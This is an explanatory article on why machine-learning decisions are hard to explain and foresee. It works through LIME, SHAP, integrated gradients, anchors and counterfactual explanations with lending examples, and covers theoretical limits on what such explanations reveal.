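# Explaining and anticipating failures of opaque machine-learning decisions

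## What makes a learned model's decisions hard to explain and hard to foresee?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. A developer collects examples, chooses a general form for the program and runs a training procedure that adjusts it until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting program is called a learned model. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to flag patients at risk, and the language models behind chatbots are learned models too.

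Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to decision, even with full access to the program. After a model makes a decision, someone may want to know why. Before the model is used on real inputs, someone should know where it will go wrong, including where failures will be rare but severe. *The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016) describes both difficulties with machine learning. It is hard to predict how a model will handle a new input, and hard to explain afterwards how it reached a particular decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes much the same view of the newest models, describing the behaviour of general-purpose AI as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly.

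Two fields study these difficulties. Interpretability research, a branch of computer science, develops methods for finding out how a learned model gets from input to output, either by probing it from the outside or by examining the numbers inside it. Its researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match how the model behaves or computes and do not merely sound plausible. The ethics of algorithms, which draws on philosophy, law and social science, studies what harm automated decisions can do, what institutions owe the people affected, and who should answer for mistakes. The 2016 paper surveyed that field's concerns, and Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues later updated the survey in *The Ethics of Algorithms: Key Problems and Solutions*.

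### How training produces a rule nobody wrote

Take a lender that wants to score loan applicants. A credit officer could write the rule by hand: so many points for a steady income, so many off for each missed payment. The officer would know what every line of that scorecard does and could defend it to an applicant. Now suppose the lender has records of past loans and builds a model from them instead. In the simplest kind, the model adds up the input variables (the items of data about an applicant, written x₁, x₂ and so on), each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability of default:

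z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the constant b are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. They start at arbitrary values. For each past loan, the training program compares p with what happened (y = 1 for a default, y = 0 for a loan repaid) and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new w = old w − η (p − y) x

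Here η is a small step size. Suppose the model gave a borrower with two missed payments a 10% chance of default, and the borrower did default. With η = 0.1, the weight on missed payments goes up by 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18, and that change alone would raise the same borrower's predicted risk to about 14%. The program makes a correction like this for each loan, often going through the whole set several times. Nobody chose the final weight on missed payments, which results from all these corrections.

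A lender can still read a model with two weights. A neural network is harder to read because it stacks weighted sums in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result upward. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first layers of an image model may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces. The training procedure finds these patterns without anyone coding them. The numbers that the nodes compute for one input are called activations. They change from one applicant to the next, while the parameters stay the same.

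Lenders do work this way. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit model at the digital bank Nubank. It combines 291 conventional input variables, such as credit bureau scores and average spending, with the customer's raw transactions, which are processed by a neural network of about 330 million parameters. Each of the 203 million rows of training data described a customer on a certain date and recorded whether that person was 65 days late on a payment six months later. The bank uses the model for credit decisions on more than 100 million people. Some models of this kind are larger. *CADENCE* (2026) reports that *PRAGMA*, a family of models from the financial company Revolut, has up to a billion parameters and was trained on 24 billion banking events.

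Nobody has to understand the rule at any point in this process. Training requires only a measure of error, and judging the resulting rule requires only an evaluation set, a batch of examples that the developer keeps out of training. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to train on 80% of the data, track the error on the other 20%, and stop when that second error begins to rise, because from then on the model is only memorising its training examples. Nubank's team tested on two million rows from a separate period and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The new model's AUC was 1.25% higher than the old one's in relative terms, about three times the gain of a typical upgrade, and Nubank put it into use. The team compared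 model sizes, data sources and ways of combining them without anyone having to state which spending patterns the network had picked up. Braithwaite and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the patterns "may not be obvious to data scientists".

Asking how the rule came about does not help much either. de Laat points out that most training procedures take the best step available at each moment, with no guarantee of reaching the best rule overall, and compares the work to engineering, where a good-enough solution will do. A different starting point could have produced a different rule with the same score. Often the only explanation for a rule is that it fitted the data well and was the one the procedure reached.

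A learned model need not be opaque, though. De Laat's own example is a decision tree, which a program grows by splitting past cases on one variable at a time, choosing whichever split best separates the classes. The program measures separation by entropy, which is 1 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a group containing only one. Suppose 50 of 100 past borrowers defaulted. Of the 40 with a recent missed payment, 32 defaulted, and of the other 60, only 18 did. Splitting on missed payments lowers the average entropy from 1 to about 0.82, and if no other variable does better, that split becomes the first question in the tree. A tree with a dozen such questions fits on a page, and a loan officer can trace any applicant through it by hand. Nubank's previous model also used trees, but it was gradient-boosted, meaning that it added up the outputs of a great many trees, so its decisions are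 much harder to trace this way.

### Where the opacity comes from

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a lender hides its model from competitors and from applicants who might game it. The second is lack of expertise, because most people cannot read program code, let alone a table of weights. The third is the scale and complexity of the model itself. Training adjusts a huge number of quantities at once, and the resulting model does not follow the steps people use when they reason. Burrell's example was a small neural network that identifies handwritten digits without dividing the job into parts a person would recognise, such as finding a closed oval or a horizontal bar.

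Suppose the lender publishes all of its model's parameters, code and training data. This removes secrecy, and although the applicant still lacks expertise, they can hire an expert, or a regulator can employ some. Anyone with the files can rerun the decision and get the same answer, down to the last activation. But the model has 330 million parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than ten years, and the expert would then know the complete rule without being able to say why it refused anybody. Nobody has a description of the rule short enough to reason with, and disclosure cannot supply one. De Laat lists this among four objections to full transparency, alongside lost privacy, gaming and damage to competition, and concludes that for now only oversight bodies should see everything. He would also prefer models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less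 accurate.

Surveys of how well firms understand their AI tend to mix Burrell's sources of opacity together. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced with the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used and 34% had a "complete understanding", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The main reason for partial understanding was the use of third-party models. That is largely a problem of secrecy and missing expertise, which a more open supplier could fix. Firms rated their own understanding, and the figures don't show how many of the 34% could explain a particular refusal. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) noted that a new edition of the survey would stay open until 31 July 2026.

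Mittelstadt and co-authors group concerns about algorithms into six types and place opacity under "inscrutable evidence", the worry that people cannot see how a conclusion follows from the data. Two other types also concern evidence. Evidence is inconclusive when a correlation is too weak to justify acting on it, and misguided when the underlying data are poor. Two more types concern effects, which are unfair outcomes and changes in how people see and organise the world. The sixth, "traceability", applies across the other five. Once an algorithm has done harm, it is hard to find the cause and the person responsible, a difficulty that philosophers discuss as the responsibility gap. None of the six types is specifically about foreseeing failures.

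### Complexity and adaptivity

Learned models' decisions are hard to explain and foresee mainly because of two properties that are easy to confuse, complexity and adaptivity. Complexity is the number of parts and interactions in a model's decision rule; the more there are, the longer a full description of the rule must be. Adaptivity is change in a model's behaviour through retraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), memory or the context it is given. A two-weight model that a lender refits every Monday is adaptive but not complex, while a huge network that keeps no memory and is never updated after release is complex but not adaptive.

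Complexity makes decisions harder to explain because a full account of each one becomes too long. If a lender uses a weighted sum, it can tell a refused applicant how much each term, such as missed payments or low income, contributed, and that list fully explains the score. In a network, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the month, the rent and what the customer bought the week before. With 291 input variables, there are 42,195 pairs and about four million triples that could interact, not counting transactions. Any explanation short enough to put in a letter leaves most of this out, and there are mathematical limits on how much a short explanation can keep.

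Knowing what the network does with one applicant doesn't settle what it does with another, which makes its decisions harder to foresee. If the 291 variables were all yes-or-no items, they would allow about 4 × 10⁸⁷ different applicants, while Nubank's evaluation set had two million rows. The comparison is a bit unfair, since nearly all of those combinations never occur among real applicants and models mostly treat similar people similarly. Still, a lender using the weighted sum could work out the result for an unusual applicant from the weights alone, whereas with the network it has to think of such an applicant and then run the model.

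Updating a model makes its past decisions harder to explain, because the model that made them is no longer in use. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant in March, retrains its model in May, and receives the applicant's complaint in June. An explanation computed from the retrained model would not show how the March decision was made. To reconstruct that decision, the lender needs both the old model and the old data, since records change too. Braithwaite and colleagues note that a transaction's amount, description and status can all change as it goes from pending to approved to reversed, so Nubank has to give its model each record as it stood on the day of scoring. Even more can change with general-purpose models, because their developers often keep fine-tuning them after release and connect them to databases of recent facts, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

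A model that adapts to changing conditions can surprise even the company that runs it. In the third quarter of 2025, applications to Upstart, an American lending marketplace that approves loans by machine learning, reached their highest level in more than three years, but the share that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Lending came to about $2.9 billion, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion, and the share price dropped 14.8%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). On its earnings call, Upstart (2025) said that volume was "less than we anticipated" because its risk models had responded to macroeconomic signals by approving fewer people and charging higher interest.

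Whether this was a failure is debatable. The Upstart (2025) results release quotes chief executive Dave Girouard describing the platform as "performing exactly as designed", while American Banker reports that he also admitted the model was "overreacting". Both descriptions can be true, because the designers wanted a model that reacts to the economy and got one, but did not know how strongly it would react that summer.

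### Why explaining and foreseeing are separate tasks

On the call, Upstart's chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed the tightening partly to outside volatility and partly to the model's design and to sampling variance, the chance involved in which data end up in a sample. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's account "confusing". Even if the account was entirely correct, nobody could use it to predict which signal the model will overreact to next, or when. Explaining one decision or one bad quarter means accounting for inputs that have already arrived, and the next failure may come from a kind of input nobody has examined.

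Checking a model's data can also reveal faults without anyone having to explain its decisions. Nubank's automated checks, which compare current transaction records with older snapshots of the same records, found that transaction timestamps changed when customers paid off "buy now, pay later" purchases early. This leaked information from the future into past data, which can make a model look better in testing than it will be in use.

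A failure rate can likewise be measured precisely for a model that nobody understands. Suppose the lender tests its model on past applicants, and 4% of the two million it would have approved defaulted. If the cases are independent, the true rate is within about 0.03 percentage points of that figure, with 95% confidence. The calculation uses nothing from inside the model. As long as future applicants resemble the tested ones, the lender can use this rate to price its loans and set aside reserves, but it still could not tell a refused applicant why the model refused the application.

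An explanation of past decisions also helps predict future ones when it reveals something general about the model's rule. If the lender discovers that its model treats any month without a salary as a sign of risk, it can explain a batch of past refusals and predict that teachers who are paid only ten months a year are likely to have trouble getting loans.

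## How can a single decision be explained from the outside?

A lender that cannot interpret its model can still run it as often as it likes. For example, it can change one item in a refused application and see whether the score changes. Most methods for explaining single decisions are systematic versions of this experiment. Their explanations are called post-hoc because a separate program produces them after the decision, without changing the model. Some of these programs need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Others also need its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input variable changes slightly.

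The methods do not all explain the same thing, as a small model shows. Suppose a lender's score f depends on two yes/no input variables, steady job and low debt. If both hold, f = 1 and the lender approves the loan. Otherwise, f = 0 and the lender refuses. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 1/4. This rule is simple enough that we can easily check each method's explanation against it.

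### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", shows which parts of an input push the output up or down for inputs close to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a rule too tangled to describe as a whole may still look like a plain weighted sum near any one input. Their program works in four steps:

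1. It describes the input as a list of items that people can recognise, each present (1) or absent (0). For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches.
2. It makes N altered copies by switching off items at random, and runs the model on each copy.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that the user sets.
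4. It picks the K items that best predict the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with close copies counting most. The fitted weights are the explanation.

Suppose an applicant has a steady job and low debt, and the program tries all four combinations of these items equally often, using ordinary straight-line distance. A copy with one item switched off then counts for a = exp(−1/σ²), where σ is the width, the copy with both off counts for a², and the fit gives each variable a weight of 1/(1 + a). For the same model and applicant, that weight is 0.98 with σ = 0.5, 0.73 with σ = 1, and 0.53 with σ = 3. The weights differ because a narrow width mostly reflects how losing either item alone removes the whole point, while a wide one counts the copy that has lost both nearly as much as the others.

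The user has to choose σ, N, K, the distance and the list of items. The list matters because it limits what can be explained. Ribeiro and co-authors give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches could explain. A weighted sum may also fit the model badly even close to the input, though the program can measure and report the misfit.

Running the model takes almost all of the computing time. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a 1,000-tree model on a 2016 laptop and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes LIME as a prototyping tool whose stability raises some concern, and SHAP as the method that credit-risk and anti-money-laundering teams have widely adopted.

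### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP divides the gap between one score and the average score among the input variables. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who contributed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models as follows. Before anyone knows anything about an applicant, the best guess at the score is the average. Reveal the applicant's values one at a time, and the expected score moves at each step. SHAP credits each move to the variable just revealed. Because the size of a move can depend on the order, it averages over all orders:

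φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for variable i, M is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. v(S) is the average score when the variables in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

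For the applicant with a steady job and low debt, v is 1/4 when nothing is known. It is 1/2 when only the job is known, since half of the people with steady jobs also have low debt, and 1/2 again when only the debt is known. When both are known it is 1. With two variables, each order has a share of 1/2, so:

φ(job) = ½ (1/2 − 1/4) + ½ (1 − 1/2) = 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8

The same calculation gives low debt 3/8 as well. The two values add up to 3/4, the difference between the score of 1 and the average of 1/4.

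Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The contributions add up to the output. A variable that is missing from the input gets zero. If the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME with its usual settings lacks the first property. In the lending example with σ = 1, its fitted sum for the approved applicant is 0.93 instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee also found that weighting the altered copies in a certain way makes a LIME-style regression return Shapley values, and they called this method Kernel SHAP. For a plain weighted sum with independent variables, the attribution reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − average xᵢ), which is close to how a credit officer would read a scorecard.

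The user's main choice is what "not knowing" a variable means and which people to compare the applicant with. If the lender compares the approved applicant only with people who have steady jobs, the average score becomes 1/2, the job gets 0 and low debt gets 1/2. Software often makes this choice by default. The kernelshap package on CRAN, the public archive for the R programming language, draws 200 random rows as the comparison group unless the user supplies one.

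When variables are correlated, SHAP's results depend on how it fills in the unknown ones. Suppose a different score depends only on the job, but everyone with a steady job has low debt and everyone else has high debt, with half of the applicants in each group. One version of SHAP fills in the unknown variables with values from random people, regardless of the known ones. For an applicant with a steady job, it gives the job 1/2 and debt 0. A second version uses only people who match on the known variables, and gives 1/4 to each, because knowing the debt reveals the job. TreeSHAP, a fast program for models made of decision trees, offers the first version and an approximation of the second, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that their results differ whenever variables are correlated. The lender can use the first version to see which variables the model uses. The second also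 counts the information each variable carries about the others.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires v for every possible group of variables, and M variables form 2 to the power M groups. Nubank's 291 variables form far too many groups to compute, so programs that work on any model estimate the values from a sample of groups. *ShaplEIG* (2026) tested such estimates with at most 512 evaluations of v per explanation, and notes that each run of a large model behind a paid interface may cost money.

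For tree models, TreeSHAP is a shortcut that computes exact values in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) reports that this added less than 50 milliseconds on a fraud-detection model. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed it at between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per decision on much larger models, with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves. On the deepest of these, which had 100 levels, rounding errors in the standard SHAP software grew so large that the attributions no longer added up to the score. Using a comparison group also takes longer. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that, with 100 comparison rows, the standard software needed 5,428 seconds to explain every row of one large dataset, or 160 seconds on a graphics processor.

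Banks already use many tree models, so this speed probably explains much of SHAP's popularity. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) describes SHAP as widely adopted in credit-risk modelling, at a time when US lending rules and supervisors are putting more weight on interpretability. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) lists uses in finance and medicine. For other kinds of model, it describes training a tree model to imitate the original and then explaining the imitation. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, some financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into sentences for call-centre staff and compliance officers.

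### Integrated gradients: adding up small changes

SHAP would need to run a neural network with thousands of input variables a huge number of times, but a single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, gives the gradient for every variable at once. The obvious way to attribute the output is to multiply each variable's gradient by its value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this can give no credit to a variable that affects the output. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

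Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal. The program moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. The method does not suit the two-variable lender because the lender's score jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient.

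Even where both methods apply, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two ratings, and an applicant has 1 for employment and 3 for savings, against a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives employment all the credit, because employment is the lower rating all along the straight path from the baseline to the applicant's ratings. The Shapley value gives each rating half, since neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one method to the other "somewhat subjective". They argued for the straight path on the grounds that no other path treats interchangeable variables alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness and gives four revised sets of conditions,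 each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

The user's main decision is which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for image models and, for text, an input in which the numbers representing each word are set to zero. Loan applications have no obvious equivalent, since an applicant with zero income and zero age is unrealistic. One answer is to average over many baselines drawn from real data, as a variant called GradientSHAP does.

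Between 20 and 300 steps along the line usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By comparison, following just one of the orders in the Shapley average would take 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, because each pixel is an input variable. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the attributions gathered on a few spots that looked like lesions, which a specialist could check against the photograph. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites the method, along with SHAP and anchors, as an example of the most prominent way to get an explanation today, but also proves limits on what such explanations can reveal about complex models. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot use the method directly, because it needs the network's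 gradients.

### Anchors: a rule that is enough for the decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a decision with a rule instead of a list of weights, because a list of weights doesn't tell a loan officer which other applicants it applies to. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that are all true of the input and almost always lead to the same decision, whatever the input's other features. An anchor's precision is the share of altered inputs that get the same decision, counting only those that meet its conditions. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet them.

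In the lending example, the anchor for an applicant with a steady job and high debt is "high debt". Its precision is 1, since the lender refuses everyone with high debt, and its coverage is 1/2. An approved applicant's anchor must include both job status and debt level, and its coverage is only 1/4.

The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It runs the model on altered inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, using most of its runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each round and looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold with high confidence. On data from the loan website Lending Club, one model of 400 boosted trees had the anchor "FICO score of 649 or less" (FICO is a common American credit score) for predicting a bad loan. For some applicants with scores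 between 649 and 699, the rule for predicting a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

The user sets the precision threshold, usually 0.95, and decides how the program alters inputs. Numbers such as income must first be grouped into bands. Britain's Alan Turing Institute warns that the cut-offs can be arbitrary and that the search may find no suitable rule. The rules get long for cases near a model's dividing line. One income model gave a man only a 57% probability of earning above $50,000, and the rule, or anchor, for his case had nine conditions, including his country, race, age band and occupation.

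The search can be slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on census data, but 513 seconds for Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, judging whether film reviews were positive. Reusing rules from earlier explanations cut that to 59 seconds. They cite a COVID-19 triage model and the analysis of vegetation maps as examples of use.

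### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that reverses the decision

A refused applicant may care less about how the score came about than about how to get a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, offer the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The lender can find such a statement without describing the model's workings at all. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the data alone, and the search for a counterfactual does the reverse. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a copy x′ of the applicant's data to minimise

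λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score the applicant wants and d measures how far the copy has moved from the original. The program raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, because any one search can get stuck, and the different results can serve as alternative suggestions.

The choice of d has a large effect. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They then looked for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. One student had earlier grades of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the suggestion was an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, although the other students' averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. The team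 then measured each change relative to how much that variable usually varies between people and added up the absolute changes, which favours altering few variables. The suggestion became an LSAT score of 34.9 with the same grades. For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

The user must also decide how many alternatives to offer and which variables may change, since people can't change some of them, such as age. Each explanation needs its own search, so the amount of computation depends on the model and on how many starting points the user tries. Tree models have no useful gradients, so they need other kinds of search. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses integer programming, a technique for optimising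 under constraints, to find plausible counterfactuals for credit approval. Much of the recent work in finance is research of this sort, including a trial on fraud-blocking decisions in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes counterfactuals as the closest thing to an explanation a rejected applicant can use, and also the most useful to someone who wants to game the model.

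For the two-variable lender, the attributions and the counterfactuals come out as follows:

| Applicant | Score | SHAP: job | SHAP: debt | Smallest change that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, low debt | 1 | +3/8 | +3/8 | Lose the job or take on high debt |
| Steady job, high debt | 0 | +1/8 | −3/8 | Get to low debt |
| No steady job, low debt | 0 | −3/8 | +1/8 | Get a steady job |
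| No steady job, high debt | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 | Do both |

The approved applicant's score would fall by the whole point if they lost their job, though they might read SHAP's 3/8 as the size of the drop. SHAP divides the credit for a result that needed both conditions, while the counterfactual looks for the smallest change to the actual applicant that would reverse the decision. The methods differ in the same way for the two applicants with high debt. SHAP gives debt −3/8 for the one with a steady job and only −1/8 for the one without, so the second applicant's debt looks like the smaller problem. But the first can get the loan by paying off debt, while the second could pay off just as much and still be refused.

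## How much does such an explanation reveal about the model?

A second lender could score the same two yes/no items, steady job and low debt, by a different rule, g. Applicants with both get 1, applicants with only one get 0.5, and applicants with neither get −1. The average is 1/4, as it was for f. An applicant with both scores 3/4 above the average at either lender, and because each rule treats the two items alike, SHAP splits the 3/4 evenly. Both lenders would therefore send this applicant the same score and the same explanation, 3/8 for the job and 3/8 for the debt. But if both approve every score above 0.25, only the second lender approves applicants who have just one of the two.

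Infinitely many other rules fit the same explanation. Any score that is 1 for applicants with both, a for those with one and −2a for those with neither will produce it. With a = −1, the approved applicant could double the score by losing the job and running up debt:

| Applicant | f (a = 0) | g (a = 0.5) | Third rule (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and low debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of the two | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
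| Neither | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP values for the applicant with both | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 |

LIME hardly separates the first two lenders either. With the width σ set to 1, it gives each item a weight of 0.73 for f and 0.77 for g. The smallest counterfactual does separate them. Losing the job is enough to reverse the approval at the first lender, while at the second the applicant would also have to take on high debt. But a careless search might report only that the applicant would have been refused with no job and high debt, which is true at both lenders.

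### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a definition of an informative explanation. The recipient starts with a set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees. The decision rules out the models that would have given this applicant a different score, and the explanation rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, for a random draw of other applicants, it rules out a combination of scores that was still possible after the decision. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

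This is a low bar. SHAP clears it at the two-item lender, because the values 3/8 and 3/8 exclude every rule that lacks the pattern 1, a, −2a, including a rule that looks only at the job. Excluding something in a tiny region around the applicant would be enough. Even so, the common methods fail when the recipient knows nothing about how complicated the model may be:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
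|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions (smooth enough to have a slope everywhere), even with a cap on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with a cap on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-variable trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
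| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a known cap on how fast they change, if the counterfactual's score comes with it |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | All of these classes |

SHAP fails for deep trees because, in the version that fills in unknown variables from random people, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and the scores of cases that match the applicant exactly on at least one variable. If the variables are continuous, like income to the penny, a randomly drawn person almost never matches. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give a thousand test applicants any scores and still match the reported SHAP values, by adjusting the scores in thin slices of the data that contain none of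 those applicants. A tree of depth 12 has at most 4,096 end points, and once the test applicants occupy all of them, no score can be adjusted without changing a test applicant's score.

The result for sums of one-variable trees is more surprising, since SHAP recovers each variable's contribution exactly in such models. But the contribution of an income of £30,000 does not determine the contribution of £30,001 if contributions can jump at any income. Gradients have a similar weakness, because adding negligibly small wiggles to a straight-line model is enough to make its gradient uninformative. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap). This matters to analysts who average SHAP values over many cases to describe a whole model.

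The nearest counterfactual is informative about the model because anyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual gets the same decision as the applicant. But practical search programs, such as the one that starts from several random points, are not guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual.

It is less clear how much a bank should worry about the theorems. Günther and colleagues count only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and they leave arguments from high probability to later work. No real credit model's output jumps with every penny of income. The theorems cover data in rows and columns, such as loan applications, and do not extend to text or language models. Günther and colleagues still see a use for these explanations in exploring data and finding bugs. They object to relying on them in legal and safety-critical settings, and suggest sending a statement about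 the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation. For example, suppose a refused applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, what the score would have been, and how fast the score can change with income. The applicant can then work out whether £44,900 would also have been enough.

### Whether a change would help

Applicants and developers usually have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot in general answer such questions better than guessing. Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the comparison group. It is linear if, in a model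 that adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

When a model has only one variable, completeness forces the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus a baseline score, whatever the model does near that applicant. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from zero to £40,000 and then slowly falls, reaching 0.9 at £50,000. With zero income as the baseline, an applicant on £50,000 gets an attribution of +0.9 for income, although earning more would lower the score. Another model that also starts at 0 but is still rising when it reaches 0.9 at £50,000 would give the same attribution. If the baseline is instead the average score, an applicant whose score equals the average gets an attribution of zero, however steeply the score depends on income.

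Any reader of such an attribution will conclude with some probability p that more income will help. More income helps under one model with this attribution and hurts under another, so the reader is right with probability p about the first and 1 − p about the second. The success rates the reader can guarantee in the two cases therefore add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that two models can behave identically near an applicant and still get different attributions.

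The proof requires a class of models rich enough to contain many functions made of straight pieces, a condition ordinary neural networks meet, and a comparison group with some values outside the range of changes the reader is asking about. It does not apply to a plain weighted sum, where the reader can answer the question from the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a mathematical analysis of random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, which suggests that the problem is not limited to models that are rare in practice.

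Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. A lender that wants to know whether £5,000 more income would help an applicant can change the income and look at the new score. For very small changes, the plain gradient is also reliable. An applicant who has only a letter can neither run the model nor compute its gradient, so the theorem matters most for the person with the least access to the model.

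### Sanity checks, manipulation and disagreement

Researchers had found problems by experiment before these theorems existed. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors proposed a test for saliency maps, pictures that mark the pixels an image model relied on. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that shows what the network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Plain gradients passed, but some popular maps, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the photograph, so they looked sensible whether or not the network had learned anything.

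Explanations can also be made misleading deliberately. Suppose that in a lender's data, half of the applicants belong to an ethnic group and live in a certain postcode, and the other half do neither. If the score depends only on the group, then for a favoured applicant the group gets a SHAP value of 1/2 and the postcode gets 0. The lender now changes the scores for the two combinations that never occur, so that the formula depends only on the postcode. The group then gets 0 and the postcode gets 1/2, although no real applicant's decision has changed. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when the data lie on a diagonal line, SHAP values computed by filling in random values are uninformative about the model's behaviour on real cases.

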